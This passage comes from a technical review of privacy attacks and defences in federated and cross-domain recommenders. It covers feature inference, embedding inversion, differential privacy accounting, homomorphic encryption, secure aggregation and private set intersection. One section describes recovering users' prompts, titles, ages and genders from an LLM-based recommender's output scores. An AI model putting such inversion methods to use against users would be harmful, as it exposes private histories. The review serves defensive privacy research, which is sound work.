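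An early version uses only the finished model and its predictions, so it would work even if the companies encrypted everything they exchanged during training. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, start with logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the publisher's only feature is the number of ads a user clicked last week, with a weight of 0.3, and the platform's own features contribute −4. If the prediction is 0.13, the platform can solve for the number of clicks x:

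0.3x − 4 = ln(0.13 / 0.87) ≈ −1.9

so x is 7. With more classes the platform gets more equations, one fewer than the number of classes. On a dataset for diagnosing faults in drives, which has 11 classes, Luo and colleagues could therefore recover 10 unknown features exactly. A purchase model has only two classes and gives one equation per click. For the 7 publisher features in FedAds, that isn't nearly enough.

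For neural networks and other complex models, the attacker trains a generator, a network that guesses the missing features from the ones the attacker already has. The attacker feeds these guesses into the joint model, compares the resulting predictions with the real ones and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference. This works best when the two companies' features are closely correlated.

In one test on a bank's marketing records, the attacker lacked 40% of the features. With every feature scaled from 0 to 1, its estimates of the missing ones had a mean squared error of 0.122, against 0.246 for random guesses. Random guessing is a weak baseline because the scatter of the guesses adds to the error. Always guessing 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.16 to 0.18, so the attack learned something about the missing features but didn't recover them precisely. Rounding the predictions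 to one decimal place stopped the equation-solving attack on logistic regression but had little effect on the generator.

Both methods need the complete model, including the publisher's half. Luo and colleagues assume that the companies share it so that they can check and explain its decisions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *UIFV*, object that companies rarely share the complete model, and attack the embeddings instead. Their attacker trains an inverse network, which takes an embedding and outputs the features behind it. Training requires pairs of features and embeddings, which the attacker can get in several ways. The table shows the percentage of features the network recovered from three datasets, on bank marketing, personal income and credit-card defaults.

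| What the attacker has | Bank | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar data, and can run it through the sender's half | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Similar data only | 96 | 81 | 96 |
| Made-up data it can run through the sender's half | 66 | 95 | 44 |
| A few of the sender's real records | 90 | 73 | 94 |
| Nothing (random guesses) | 21 | 11 | 14 |

An attacker with only similar data first trains a shadow model of the sender's half, using its own part of the joint model as a guide. An attacker that knows some of the sender's real records can skip this step. Yang and colleagues suggest that an employee might leak these records, but an advertising platform could perhaps get some by clicking ads from test accounts. The attack gave reasonable results with as few as 8 known records and improved with more.

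An attacker often can't run its own data through the sender's half, because in normal use the platform asks for a prediction about a particular customer and the publisher looks up that customer's features itself. *CausShield* (2026) assumes that the sender forbids these direct queries, but that the attacker knows the design of the sender's half and may have similar data. So the second row of the table is probably more realistic than the first.

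The scoring behind these percentages is also somewhat lenient. A guessed number counts as correct if it is off by no more than a tenth of its full range, so if most customers have similar values, always guessing a typical one could score well. Yang and colleagues don't report that baseline. The task was also fairly easy, because each embedding used 100 numbers to encode only half of a table's 14 to 23 columns. FedAds has 1.3 million ads, and working out from 32 numbers which ones a user clicked would be much harder. The results show that a platform might learn a customer's job or education from an embedding, but they give little evidence about whether it could recover a click history.

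Disguising the predictions may not help if the platform can request them repeatedly for the same customer. *PRIVEE* (2025) tests a defence that disguises predictions. On two image datasets, the error in the attacker's reconstruction shrank roughly in proportion to the number of repeated requests.

### Recovering a prompt from a recommender's scores

A recommender's output can leak a lot more when it contains more than one probability. Recommenders built on large language models receive a text prompt containing a user's history and sometimes their age and gender, then score every word or word fragment they could produce next. These scores depend on the whole prompt, so they act as an embedding of it.

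The attack in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* assumes that the attacker can see the recommender's scores and send it many prompts. The attacker writes 1.5 million prompts using public film or book ratings, collects the scores for each, and trains a smaller language model to turn scores back into text. Given a victim's scores, this model generates five guesses at the victim's prompt. The attacker runs them through the recommender and keeps the one whose scores are most similar to the victim's.

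The experiments covered two recommenders. TALLRec describes a user's history only by titles, while CoLLM also includes embeddings from a conventional recommender. The table shows the share of titles the attack recovered and the share of prompts in which it got both age and gender exactly right.

| Recommender | Film titles | Age and gender, films | Book titles | Age and gender, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
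| TALLRec | 65% | 87% | 35% | 83% |
| CoLLM | 51% | 50% | 26% | 28% |

When a dataset had no ages or genders, the researchers assigned them at random. Because these values were unrelated to people's tastes, the attack must have recovered them from the scores.

The attacker needs training data from the right domain. A version of the attack trained on general instructions recovered almost no titles. About 96% of the film titles in the test also appeared in the attacker's training prompts, compared with 83% of the book titles, which partly explains why film titles were easier to recover. Book titles are also longer, and the attack almost never recovered the longest ones. Making the recommender worse did little to protect users. Deliberately corrupting TALLRec's training data lowered its AUC from 0.66 to 0.59, but the attack still recovered 63% of film titles.

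Longer histories were harder to recover. Accuracy fell by 20% to 24% as the number of titles in the prompt rose from three to eleven, and many real users have watched hundreds of films. The simplest precaution is to return only the recommendation, without the scores, because a "yes" or "no" contains far less information about the prompt.

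## Why is adding noise not enough?

Adding random noise to an embedding or update can limit what any recipient learns from it, even with methods not yet invented. But a strong limit takes so much noise that the recommendations usually get much worse. Designers of cross-domain recommenders have mostly used less noise, which gives users a weak guarantee or none.

### What differential privacy guarantees

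Differential privacy is the formal version of this idea. In local differential privacy, a phone or company randomises its data before sending them, so users don't have to trust the recipient. Pham and colleagues give the usual definition. For any two possible inputs x and x′, and any set S of messages:

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the randomising procedure, ε (the privacy budget) sets how strict the limit is, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. When δ is zero, M is at most e^ε times as likely to produce a given message from one person's data as from anyone else's.

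The recipient's odds can therefore change by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose an employer's analyst thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that an employee bought a pregnancy test. At ε = 4, the factor is about 55, so a message from the employee's phone can raise the odds to about 55 to 99, or a probability of 36%.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest a 1% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|
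| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 times | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 97% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

Many messages reveal less than this, but some simple methods reach the limit. For example, a phone could answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and incorrectly otherwise. At ε = 4, the answer is correct 98.2% of the time, and a "yes" raises the analyst's estimate from 1% to 36%, the limit shown in the table.

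The limit holds whatever auxiliary data the analyst has, and no later computation on the message can weaken it. If it covers a person's whole history, it also limits what the analyst can infer from the message about that person's gender or age.

### How repeated messages weaken the guarantee

Federated training takes many rounds, and each message can shift the odds again. Ten messages at ε = 1 can each multiply the odds by up to about 2.7, for a combined factor of about 22,000. This is the same limit as for one message at ε = 10. Adding up the ε values in this way is called basic composition.

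Noise protects an embedding less each time the embedding is shared, because the recipient can average the copies. If a company sends the same embedding 100 times with fresh noise each time, averaging reduces the noise to a tenth.

More careful accounting helps when there are many releases, each with a small ε. *Differential Private Knowledge Transfer for Privacy-Preserving Cross-Domain Recommendation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a rule under which the total ε grows with the square root of the number of releases, in exchange for a small δ. With δ at 1 in 100,000, a thousand releases at ε = 0.01 total about 2.2, compared with 10 under simple addition. For ten releases at ε = 1, simple addition gives the lower total.

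### One interaction or a whole history

A value of ε is hard to interpret unless you know which data it protects. A guarantee for a user's whole vector makes any two histories hard to tell apart, while a guarantee for one interaction does this only for histories that differ in one entry. If the guarantee for one interaction has ε = 1, the ε between two histories that differ in 20 entries may be as high as 20.

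A one-interaction guarantee can also protect a single purchase less than its ε suggests. Someone who buys a pregnancy test may also buy vitamins, a book of baby names and a cot. Each purchase shifts the message slightly, so together they can raise an attacker's estimate of the odds that the person bought the test by a factor of more than e^ε.

### Clipping and dimension

The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, the most that a message can change when the protected data change. For bell-curve (Gaussian) noise, a standard formula gives the standard deviation to add to each number:

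σ = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

A learned embedding has no maximum length, so its sensitivity has no limit. The sender can set a limit by clipping, which shrinks any vector longer than a chosen length to that length. If that length is 1, two embeddings can differ by at most 2. With δ at 1 in 100,000, each number in the embedding needs noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7 at ε = 1, or 1.2 at ε = 8.

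Each number in an embedding gets its own noise, so the total noise grows with the number of dimensions. At ε = 8, it is nearly 5 times as long as the longest embedding allowed for a 16-number embedding, and nearly 14 times as long for a 128-number one. Recommendations suffer less than these ratios suggest, because a dot product includes only the noise that lies along the item's vector. Still, if that vector has length 1, the true score is at most 1, and the noise added to it has a standard deviation of 1.2.

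Some systems use Laplace noise. The amount needed depends on the sum of the absolute changes in all the numbers, which can grow much faster with dimension than the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the change. Pham and colleagues point out that a published search-ranking system clipped the length when its Laplace noise required a limit on the sum. For a model with 136 weights, the sum can be almost 12 times the length, so the noise could be too small by the same factor.

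### Noise in cross-domain recommenders

*Win-Win* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) describes P2FCDR, in which two companies improve each other's recommendations by exchanging embeddings of their shared customers. Each company rotates its 128-number embeddings to fit the other's model, adds Laplace noise of scale 0.02 to every number and sends them. Both companies have the rotation and can reverse it, so it doesn't protect the embeddings.

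P2FCDR's recommendations remained good. In tests with Amazon data, it ranked a film the user had actually chosen in the top ten of 100 for 61.2% of users, compared with 49.2% for a basic recommender trained only on film data. Recommendation quality fell noticeably once the noise scale exceeded 0.04.

However, Chen, Zhang and colleagues don't state an ε or clip the embeddings, so the noise gives no definite privacy guarantee. Even if each of the 128 numbers could vary by only 0.1, one exchange would have an ε of 128 × 0.1 / 0.02 = 640, which is too large to guarantee meaningful privacy. The companies also exchange embeddings repeatedly during training, which raises the total ε. The real leak might be small, but the researchers didn't test whether an attack could recover anything.

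PriCDR, the system of Chen, Wu and colleagues, sends a disguised version of the whole rating matrix instead of embeddings. It first strengthens every pattern in the matrix, even faint ones, so that no single rating stands out. It then replaces each user's ratings with a few hundred random mixtures of them. The mixing weights are the same for everyone, so users with similar ratings still have similar mixtures. The company publishes the result only once, so leakage doesn't build up over many rounds.

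PriCDR's guarantee covers a change to one rating. Chen, Wu and colleagues call one of their results "user-level", but its proof also compares matrices that differ in a single rating. When they used film ratings from the Chinese review site Douban to recommend books, quality stopped improving at about ε = 2. That is a meaningful limit for one rating, because an attacker who starts out 1% sure of something about it can become at most 7% sure. For a user with 20 ratings, however, adding up the ε for each rating gives 40. When Amazon music ratings were used to recommend books, quality kept improving until ε reached 32, which gives almost no formal protection even to a single rating.

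### What FedGCDR's theorem rules out

FedGCDR, the graph-based system of Yang and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the user vectors that pass between domains. It uses ε = 8 for each publication step, so even one step could raise an attacker's confidence in a guess from 1% to 97%. The amount of noise also depends on the sensitivity, which Yang and colleagues don't state.

When FedGCDR used 15 other domains to recommend CDs, adding noise reduced the share of users whose test CD ranked in the top five from 52.7% to 49.6%. A recommender trained on CDs alone reached 41.2%. Part of the noisy version's advantage may come from FedGCDR's design, but the noisy vectors probably still contain useful information about people's taste. The same information could help an attacker infer gender or age.

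Yang and colleagues also give a theorem about an attacker who could perfectly recover the original user and item vectors if there were no noise. If the noise has length N, the attacker's error is at least N/L, so any noise prevents a perfect reconstruction. L is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the model's output can change for a given change in its input.

This is a very weak result because it holds however small the noise is. If L is 1 and the noise has length 0.000001, the theorem guarantees an error of only 0.000001. An attacker also doesn't need to recover the exact values. If they estimate three entries in a history as 0.93, 0.04 and 0.88, they can round them to 1, 0 and 1 and get all three right.

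The perfect reconstruction that the theorem rules out was already impossible without noise. Yang and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction requires every possible input to give a different output, but FedGCDR's vectors have only 8 numbers, so many different inputs give the same output. The theorem sets no useful limit on partial recovery, such as identifying a few likely purchases. Any such limit has to come from the differential privacy guarantee, which is loose at ε = 8.

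### Noise against interaction inference

Yuan and colleagues tested noise as a defense against their shadow-model attack, in which a server tries to separate a user's real interactions from decoys. Each phone added Gaussian noise to its item embeddings before uploading them. The table shows the attack's F1 score (random guessing scores about 0.20) and the change in how often the recommender put a test item in its top ten.

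| System and data | F1, no noise | F1, noise 0.01 | F1, noise 0.1 | Change in top-ten hits, noise 0.01 | Change in top-ten hits, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-NCF, MovieLens | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −20% | −54% |
| Fed-NCF, Steam | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 | −32% | −67% |
| Fed-NCF, Amazon | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.21 | −31% | −44% |
| Fed-LightGCN, MovieLens | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | −10% | −23% |
| Fed-LightGCN, Steam | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.22 | −1% | −26% |
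| Fed-LightGCN, Amazon | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.22 | −4% | −13% |

Only the larger amount of noise brought the attack close to random guessing, and it also reduced top-ten hits by between 13% and 67%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that noise doesn't protect users enough to justify the loss of quality. This is convincing for Fed-NCF but too harsh for Fed-LightGCN. On Steam, the smaller amount of noise reduced the attack's F1 from 0.60 to 0.34 with almost no loss of quality, though the attack would still do better than chance.

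Yuan and colleagues call this method local differential privacy, but they don't clip the embeddings or state an ε, so their results show only how noise affects one fairly weak attack. Pham and colleagues tested their stronger attack, RAIFLE, against noise set for several values of ε, using a sensitivity of 0.1 and a δ of 1 in 100 million. They scored the attack by the chance that it ranks a real interaction above a decoy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

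| Data | ε = 1 | ε = 20 | ε = 100 | ε = 500 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Steam | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The noise protected users better than its formal guarantee suggests. At ε = 100 the guarantee is meaningless, yet on MovieLens the attack did only slightly better than guessing. One reason is that the guarantee covers the worst case for any user and any attack, while the table shows an average for one attack.

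At such a high ε, though, noise loses its main advantage over other defences. The only evidence that it protects users is that a particular attack failed, and a better attack might succeed.

Even this protection probably makes recommendations much less accurate. With Pham and colleagues' settings, ε = 100 corresponds to noise of about 0.01 on each number. In Yuan and colleagues' test, Fed-NCF lost between 20% and 32% of its top-ten hits with that much noise. This comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments differ.

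Pham and colleagues measured how much added noise lowers the quality of search ranking, and the drop depended heavily on the model. At ε = 100, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by about 5% for a linear model and by 12% to 23% for a neural network. They note that people who use local differential privacy often choose an ε in the hundreds to keep their models useful.

### Adding noise after aggregation

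One way to reduce the noise is to protect the sum of many updates instead of each one. Suppose 1,000 phones send updates clipped to the same maximum length. Changing one person's update changes the sum by no more than the update itself changed, so the sum needs only as much noise as a single phone would add to protect its own update. If every phone adds that much, the noise in the sum is about 32 times (the square root of 1,000) as large as necessary.

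A trusted party could add the noise after summing the updates. Alternatively, each phone could add 1/32 of the usual amount, so that together they add the full amount. The second method protects users only if encryption keeps the server from seeing individual updates.

A server that manipulates what it sends users can still weaken the protection. In one of Pham and colleagues' tests, the server sent items with all-zero features to every user except the target. Those users' updates were zero before any noise was added, so the sum contained only the target's update and everyone's noise. Without noise, the attack recovered the target's clicks perfectly, however many people took part. When each phone added noise at ε = 500, the attack on a linear model scored 0.75 with 10 participants, 0.60 with 100 and 0.54 with 1,000.

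These results depend on the other participants being real and adding their noise. A server that fills the round with fake users can leave their noise out. Aggregation also can't help when a bookshop sends a film site an embedding for each shared customer, because the film site needs the individual embeddings.

### Hiding only similar records

Two 2026 proposals reduce the noise by narrowing the guarantee. *Ball Differential Privacy* (Margaryan and Gupta, 2026) argues that someone trying to reconstruct a record is usually choosing between similar candidates, so hiding the difference between very dissimilar ones is of little use. Its method applies the usual definition of differential privacy only to replacements within a chosen distance r of the real record. The noise is proportional to r, and a large enough r gives ordinary differential privacy.

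They tested this method on classifiers trained on text and image embeddings, adding noise to the finished classifier. At ε = 2, with r set to the median distance between records with the same label, accuracy was 0.57 to 36.47 percentage points higher than with ordinary differential privacy. The largest gain was on customers' questions to a bank, where accuracy rose from 27% to 64%. In a test where the attacker knew every other record and had ten candidates for the missing one, the two methods gave similar protection.

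The guarantee weakens beyond the radius. For one common way of setting Gaussian noise, ε grows in proportion to distance, so a classifier with ε = 2 for replacements within a distance of 0.5 has ε = 8 for a replacement at a distance of 2. Margaryan and Gupta also leave the label unprotected. The company has to choose the radius without using private data, or protect that calculation too.

The same idea could apply to shared user embeddings, although Margaryan and Gupta didn't test this. In the simplest recommender, with a fixed item table, adding a book to someone's history moves their embedding by an amount that depends only on the book. A radius just large enough to cover any such move would hide a single purchase, much as a one-interaction guarantee does. But the recipient could still learn the person's broad taste, and perhaps their gender.

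### Adding more noise to sensitive dimensions

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARSE, a method that adds less noise to the numbers in an embedding that seem harmless. SPARSE starts with a list of sensitive words, such as names or diseases. It compares the embeddings of sentences with and without those words, learns which numbers change most, and adds more noise to them.

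On embeddings of clinical notes, an attack recovered the patient's sex 88% of the time without noise. Adding equal noise to every number in the embeddings reduced this to 43%, and SPARSE reduced it to 28%. In a sentence-similarity test, the attack recovered 60% of sensitive words without noise, 22% with equal noise and 19% with SPARSE. SPARSE also kept the embeddings more useful. They scored 65 on the similarity task, compared with 61 with equal noise and 74 without noise. With half as much noise, the two methods performed almost equally.

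SPARSE weakens the guarantee in two ways. Its ε applies per unit of distance, so two very different texts can be easy to tell apart even when ε is small. It also weights distance so that changes in sensitive numbers count for less and changes in the others count for more. Numbers it classifies as irrelevant get almost no noise. For a change in one of those numbers, the ε per unit of ordinary distance can be 1,000 times the stated value.

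Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that concepts missing from the list may get less protection. When they protected the names of weekdays, the attack's success fell by 76% for the chosen words, 46% for similar words and 12% for unrelated ones.

A recommender's embedding of 8 or 16 numbers may use every number for several kinds of taste, leaving few that are safe to send with little noise. It is also hard to list every purchase that reveals something private. A bookshop that protected only purchases of pregnancy books could still reveal that a customer is expecting a baby if they bought a guide to choosing baby names.

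## How far does encryption help?

Encryption can stop a server from reading any one person's update, which blocks the attacks that recover ratings from a single upload. It protects a bookshop's customers much less when the film site has to decrypt their embeddings to use them.

Ordinary encrypted connections, like those that banks use for their websites, stop outsiders from reading a message in transit, but the intended recipient decrypts the message and can then run any attack on it. To limit what the recipient learns, the sender needs specialised cryptography that lets the recipient calculate with numbers it can't read.

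### Adding encrypted gradients

Additively homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Chai and colleagues use the Paillier scheme, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. In a toy version with a tiny key, 2 might encrypt to 158 and 3 to 154. The server multiplies 158 by 154, divides by 225 and keeps the remainder, which is 32. Only someone with the secret key can tell that 32 stands for 5. Each encryption also includes a fresh random number, so encrypting 2 again will probably give a different result.

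Their system, FedMF, works like this:

1. One user generates a public key, which encrypts, and a secret key, which decrypts. Everyone gets the public key, but only the users get the secret one.
2. The server encrypts the item table with the public key.
3. Each phone downloads the table, decrypts it, calculates its gradients, encrypts them and uploads them.
4. The server subtracts the encrypted gradients from the encrypted table, and the phones return to step 3.

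The encryption doesn't change the results of the calculations, so the recommendations are as good as without it, but the calculations are slow. In a test with 610 users, 2,560 films and embeddings of 100 numbers, one round took 5,786 seconds, or more than an hour and a half, and the server's calculations accounted for about 95% of that. At this rate, 50 rounds would take over three days. The test used 1,024-bit keys, and the 2,048-bit keys usually recommended now would be even slower.

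Those figures are for phones that upload a row for every film, with encrypted zeros for films the user hasn't rated. When phones uploaded only the rows for rated films, a round took 335 seconds, but the server could see which films each user had rated.

FedMF's main weakness is that all users share the same secret key. If one of them gives it to the server, the server can decrypt everyone's uploads, including any it has stored. *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (2023) calls the assumption that no user will do this "hard to guarantee in reality". In a service that anyone can join, the operator could get the key itself by opening an account.

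Users could also spy on each other. In the protocol Chai and colleagues describe, the server applies each upload as it arrives. A user who downloads the table just before and just after someone else's upload can decrypt both versions and subtract one from the other to get that person's gradients. Chai and colleagues assume that all users are honest and leave dishonest ones to future work.

One remedy is to split the secret key among the users, so that many must cooperate to decrypt anything. *Flamingo* (2023), which proposes a different method, says that this is very resource-intensive for vectors as long as those in federated learning.

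### Hiding ratings behind a private prediction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Secure Federated Recommendation with Personalized Mask*, try to avoid most of the cryptography. Each phone first trains a small private model on its own user's ratings, using information such as a film's genre. It then subtracts the private model's prediction from each rating, and the phones train the shared recommender on the differences. If the private model predicts 4.2 stars for a documentary and the user gives it 5, the phone trains on 0.8. Reconstructing the 0.8 from the gradients doesn't directly reveal the 5 to the server. To make a recommendation, the phone adds the private model's prediction back to the shared recommender's.

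This does not reduce accuracy. On a small MovieLens dataset, the typical prediction error fell from 0.949 stars to 0.922, partly because the private models use information that the basic recommender lacks. Some users have too few ratings to train a good private model, so their phones use secure aggregation instead, as described below.

The evidence for privacy is weaker. Yang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows a user's highest and lowest ratings and stretches the masked ratings to fit that range. Under a strict definition of success, the attacker rarely recovered more than half of a user's ratings. In another attack, meant to identify each user's favourite films, fewer than half of the top choices were right for most users. But picking a tenth of a user's films at random would find only about a tenth of their favourites, so a success rate just below half could still be a serious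 leak.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem in which they call the mask "(ε, δ)-private", but the term is unrelated to differential privacy here. The theorem shows only that a private model with enough ratings will predict nearly as well as the best model of its type. It does not limit what an attacker can learn from the remainder, which shows where a person's ratings depart from their usual taste. The server also still gets the list of films each user has rated, because the phones send gradients only for those films.

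### Random masks that cancel out

Secure aggregation gives a server the sum of many updates without revealing any individual update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol in which each pair of phones agrees on a random number. One phone adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have one number to send, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100, as a clock wraps round at 12. Ana and Ben agree on 37, Ana and Cleo on 81, and Ben and Cleo on 64.

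| User | Real number | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | +37, +81 | 23 |
| Ben | 0 | −37, +64 | 27 |
| Cleo | 12 | −81, −64 | 67 |

The server adds 23, 27 and 67 to get 117, which wraps round to 17, the sum of the real numbers. The server can't infer anything about Ana's real number from 23 alone, because with random masks every real number is equally likely to produce it. An actual update has thousands or millions of numbers, so each pair of phones agrees on one short secret and uses it to generate all the masks.

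If Cleo's battery dies before she uploads, her masks don't cancel and the sum is useless. Each phone therefore splits its secrets into shares beforehand and sends them to the other phones. If enough phones remain, the server can use their shares to reconstruct Cleo's masks and remove them. But if her upload was only late, the server would then have both her masked numbers and the masks. To prevent this from exposing her numbers, each phone also adds an extra random mask. For each user, the server can request the shares that reveal the paired masks or those that reveal the extra one, and honest phones never send both.

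The protocol works even if up to a third of the phones drop out. With 16,384 phones and about 17 million numbers in each update, a phone sends roughly twice as much data as it would without protection. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each phone exchanges secrets with only a few others, so doubling the number of phones roughly doubles the server's work instead of quadrupling it.

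Masks are also much faster than homomorphic encryption. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Federated Matrix Factorization* repeated FedMF's test with masks, and a round with 2,560 films took 297 seconds instead of 5,786. When phones sent only the rows for films their users had rated, a round took 18 seconds instead of 335. The masked system assumes that no user drops out.

It also lets users check that the server has added correctly. For each film, every phone publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of its unmasked contribution. Multiplying everyone's hashes gives the hash of the correct sum, which users can compare with the hash of the server's result. However, this check appears to reveal which films each person has rated, even when the phones send all rows. For an unrated film, a phone's contribution is a fixed fraction of the film's current vector. The server has that vector, so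 it can calculate the hash an unrated film would produce. If a phone publishes a different hash, the user must have rated the film.

### Why large catalogues are a problem

Phones that send every row mostly send zeros, while phones that send only the rows they need reveal the user's history.

*Secure Federated Submodel Learning* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) estimates the size of the item table at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Taobao had about two billion items, so even with only 18 numbers per item, the table would take up 134 gigabytes. A user who had looked at 100 items would need only 100 rows, or about 7 kilobytes.

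Secure aggregation can't protect a row that only one phone sends. Niu and colleagues found that, with 100 users in a round, an item's update came from a single user 86.7% of the time. If only Alice sends a row for an item, the sum for that row is her own update, and the server knows it is hers. If Bob and Charlie send zeros for the same item, the server gets the same sum but can't tell which of the three it came from.

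In their solution, the phones first work out which items at least one of them needs, without revealing who needs which. Each phone then sends rows for all these items, with zeros for the ones it doesn't need. On a month of Taobao data, this cut communication by 80% compared with sending the whole table, with the same level of privacy. Users can send less by randomly leaving out some of the rows, but the server can then infer with more confidence which items they used.

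*SecEmb* describes a way to avoid sending the zeros at all, using two servers that both have the item table. To fetch item 3 from a catalogue of four, a phone could write its request as (0, 0, 1, 0) and split it into two random-looking lists that add up to it:

(7, 2, 5, 9) + (−7, −2, −4, −9) = (0, 0, 1, 0)

Each server gets one list, multiplies every row of the table by the matching number in its list, and returns the sum. When the phone adds the two answers, everything cancels except row 3. Neither server can determine which row the phone looked up.

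These lists would be as long as the catalogue, so SecEmb replaces them with short keys from which each server can generate its own list. The length of a key grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Uploads work similarly, except that the phone splits its change to the row instead of a 1. Each server adds up its shares from all users, and the servers then combine their totals. Phones also pad their requests to a fixed number of items, so the servers can't tell how many a user has rated.

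The reductions are largest for simple models with big catalogues. For matrix factorisation on 93,386 businesses from the review site Yelp, the upload per round shrank from 47.8 megabytes to 0.52, a factor of about 90. The time the phone needed to prepare it fell from 51 milliseconds to 0.74, a factor of about 70, though 51 milliseconds was already short. On an Amazon dataset with 9.3 million items, uploads for a different type of recommender shrank by a factor of about 2,500.

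SecEmb reduces upload size much less when the recommender includes a large neural network, because every phone still has to send updates for the whole network. With one such model, uploads were 16 times smaller on Yelp but only 5% smaller on the smallest film dataset.

The method fails completely if the two servers share their keys, because together they can read every request and update. It still works if one server colludes with any number of users, as long as the other server is honest. A recommender company would therefore need an independent organisation to run the second server. Chai and colleagues designed FedMF partly to avoid relying on such a third party, because they thought one would be hard to find.

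### Matching customers without exchanging lists

Companies that share user embeddings or train a model on matched records first have to find their overlapping users. Sending each other hashed phone numbers isn't safe, because either company could hash every possible phone number and look up the results. Private set intersection prevents this. One common version works as follows:

1. Each company converts its customers' phone numbers into large numbers with the same public hash function.
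2. The bookshop raises each of its numbers to a secret power a, and the film site raises each of its own to a secret power b. They exchange the results.
3. Each company raises the other's numbers to its own secret power, and they compare the results.

A shared customer with the number h appears in both lists with the same value, because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ. The arithmetic is done modulo a large prime, which makes it impractical to work out a or b, or to reverse the calculation for customers who are not shared.

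The list of matches is itself private information. If the film site's partner is an addiction clinic instead of a bookshop, then even before the companies share any embeddings, a match suggests that a customer has been treated for addiction. A company could also add the phone numbers of people who aren't its customers to its list to find out whether its partner serves them. The basic protocol has no check against this.

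Some protocols calculate a total over the matched records without revealing who matched. That may be enough to measure whether an advertisement worked, but a film site that wants to personalise its recommendations for shared customers has to know who they are.

### What the sum still reveals

Even with perfect secure aggregation, the server sees the sum of users' updates, and in a recommender many rows of that sum may each come from a single user. If the 86.7% figure from Taobao holds, most of the non-zero rows in a round of 100 users are individual users' updates without their names.

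The server may be able to work out which of these rows come from the same person. After one training step in matrix factorisation, ignoring the penalty term, all rows from one person lie along the same line, and rows from different people almost never do. The server could therefore group the rows by direction to get a list of items for each unnamed user. It might then identify some users from a few publicly known purchases. This follows from the algebra, not from an experiment. Grouping the rows would be harder with neural networks, or if phones train for many steps before uploading.

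Adding noise can limit what the combined update reveals. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a working film recommender in which phones encrypt their updates and also add noise (ε = 2), because the combined update could reveal users' preferences.

A server that breaks the rules can learn more. If Ben and Cleo are fake accounts that the server controls, it can subtract their numbers from the sum and get Ana's. It can also collect the shares for both of Ana's masks by telling some phones that she has dropped out and others that she is still there. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by requiring more phones to cooperate before the server can remove a mask. The minimum is just over half of the phones against an honest-but-curious server and two thirds against one that lies about dropouts. It rises to four fifths if the server can also read the memory of some phones.

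A higher minimum doesn't help if the server interferes while the phones are agreeing on their secrets. Phones can't contact each other directly, so they exchange public keys through the server, which could replace those keys with its own. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this risk because phones usually have no independent way to check each other's identity. Their protocol still protects users if someone breaks into an honest server after the key exchange, even if the intruder gets a complete record of the traffic.

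The active server in RAIFLE can bypass the encryption without breaking it by sending out items that make every user's update zero except the target's.

### Computing recommendations on encrypted data

None of these methods helps when a film site has to decrypt a bookshop customer's embedding to use it. The film site could instead calculate its recommendations while the embedding stays encrypted.

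Fully homomorphic encryption, which supports multiplication as well as addition, makes this possible. *HE-LRM* (Mahajan, Garimella and colleagues, 2025) uses it to run a complete neural recommender that predicts whether someone will click on an advertisement. The user's side encrypts the inputs, and the server runs the model on them and returns the score still encrypted.

Looking up embeddings is the hard part because the server can't read the number of the row it needs. The user could send an encrypted list with a 1 for the right row and a 0 for every other, but for a model with 33.8 million rows this would take more than a gigabyte per prediction. Mahajan and colleagues instead write each row number in base 4 and give each digit its own small table. For row 14, which is 3 × 4 + 2, the server adds row 3 of one table to row 2 of another. This makes the list far shorter, but the recommender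 has to be trained with the smaller tables.

One encrypted prediction, which covers a single advertisement, took 154 to 247 milliseconds on one graphics processor, or 88 to 103 seconds on one thread of an ordinary processor, not counting the time to send data. The graphics processor times are close to the 66 to 150 milliseconds that commercial recommenders aim for without encryption. However, even when Mahajan and colleagues processed many predictions together, the same graphics processor completed only about 51 a second, so scoring 1,000 candidates for one user would take about 20 seconds.

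This method protects the embedding only if the film site never sees the scores. If the scores are dot products, each one gives the film site an equation about the embedding. For example, if films with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) score 0.75 and 0.50, the embedding must be (0.5, 0.25). Recovering an embedding of 100 numbers would usually take 100 scores. The customer's phone could keep the key, decrypt the scores and choose what to display, but the film site might still learn something from the films the customer then opens.

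### Trusted hardware

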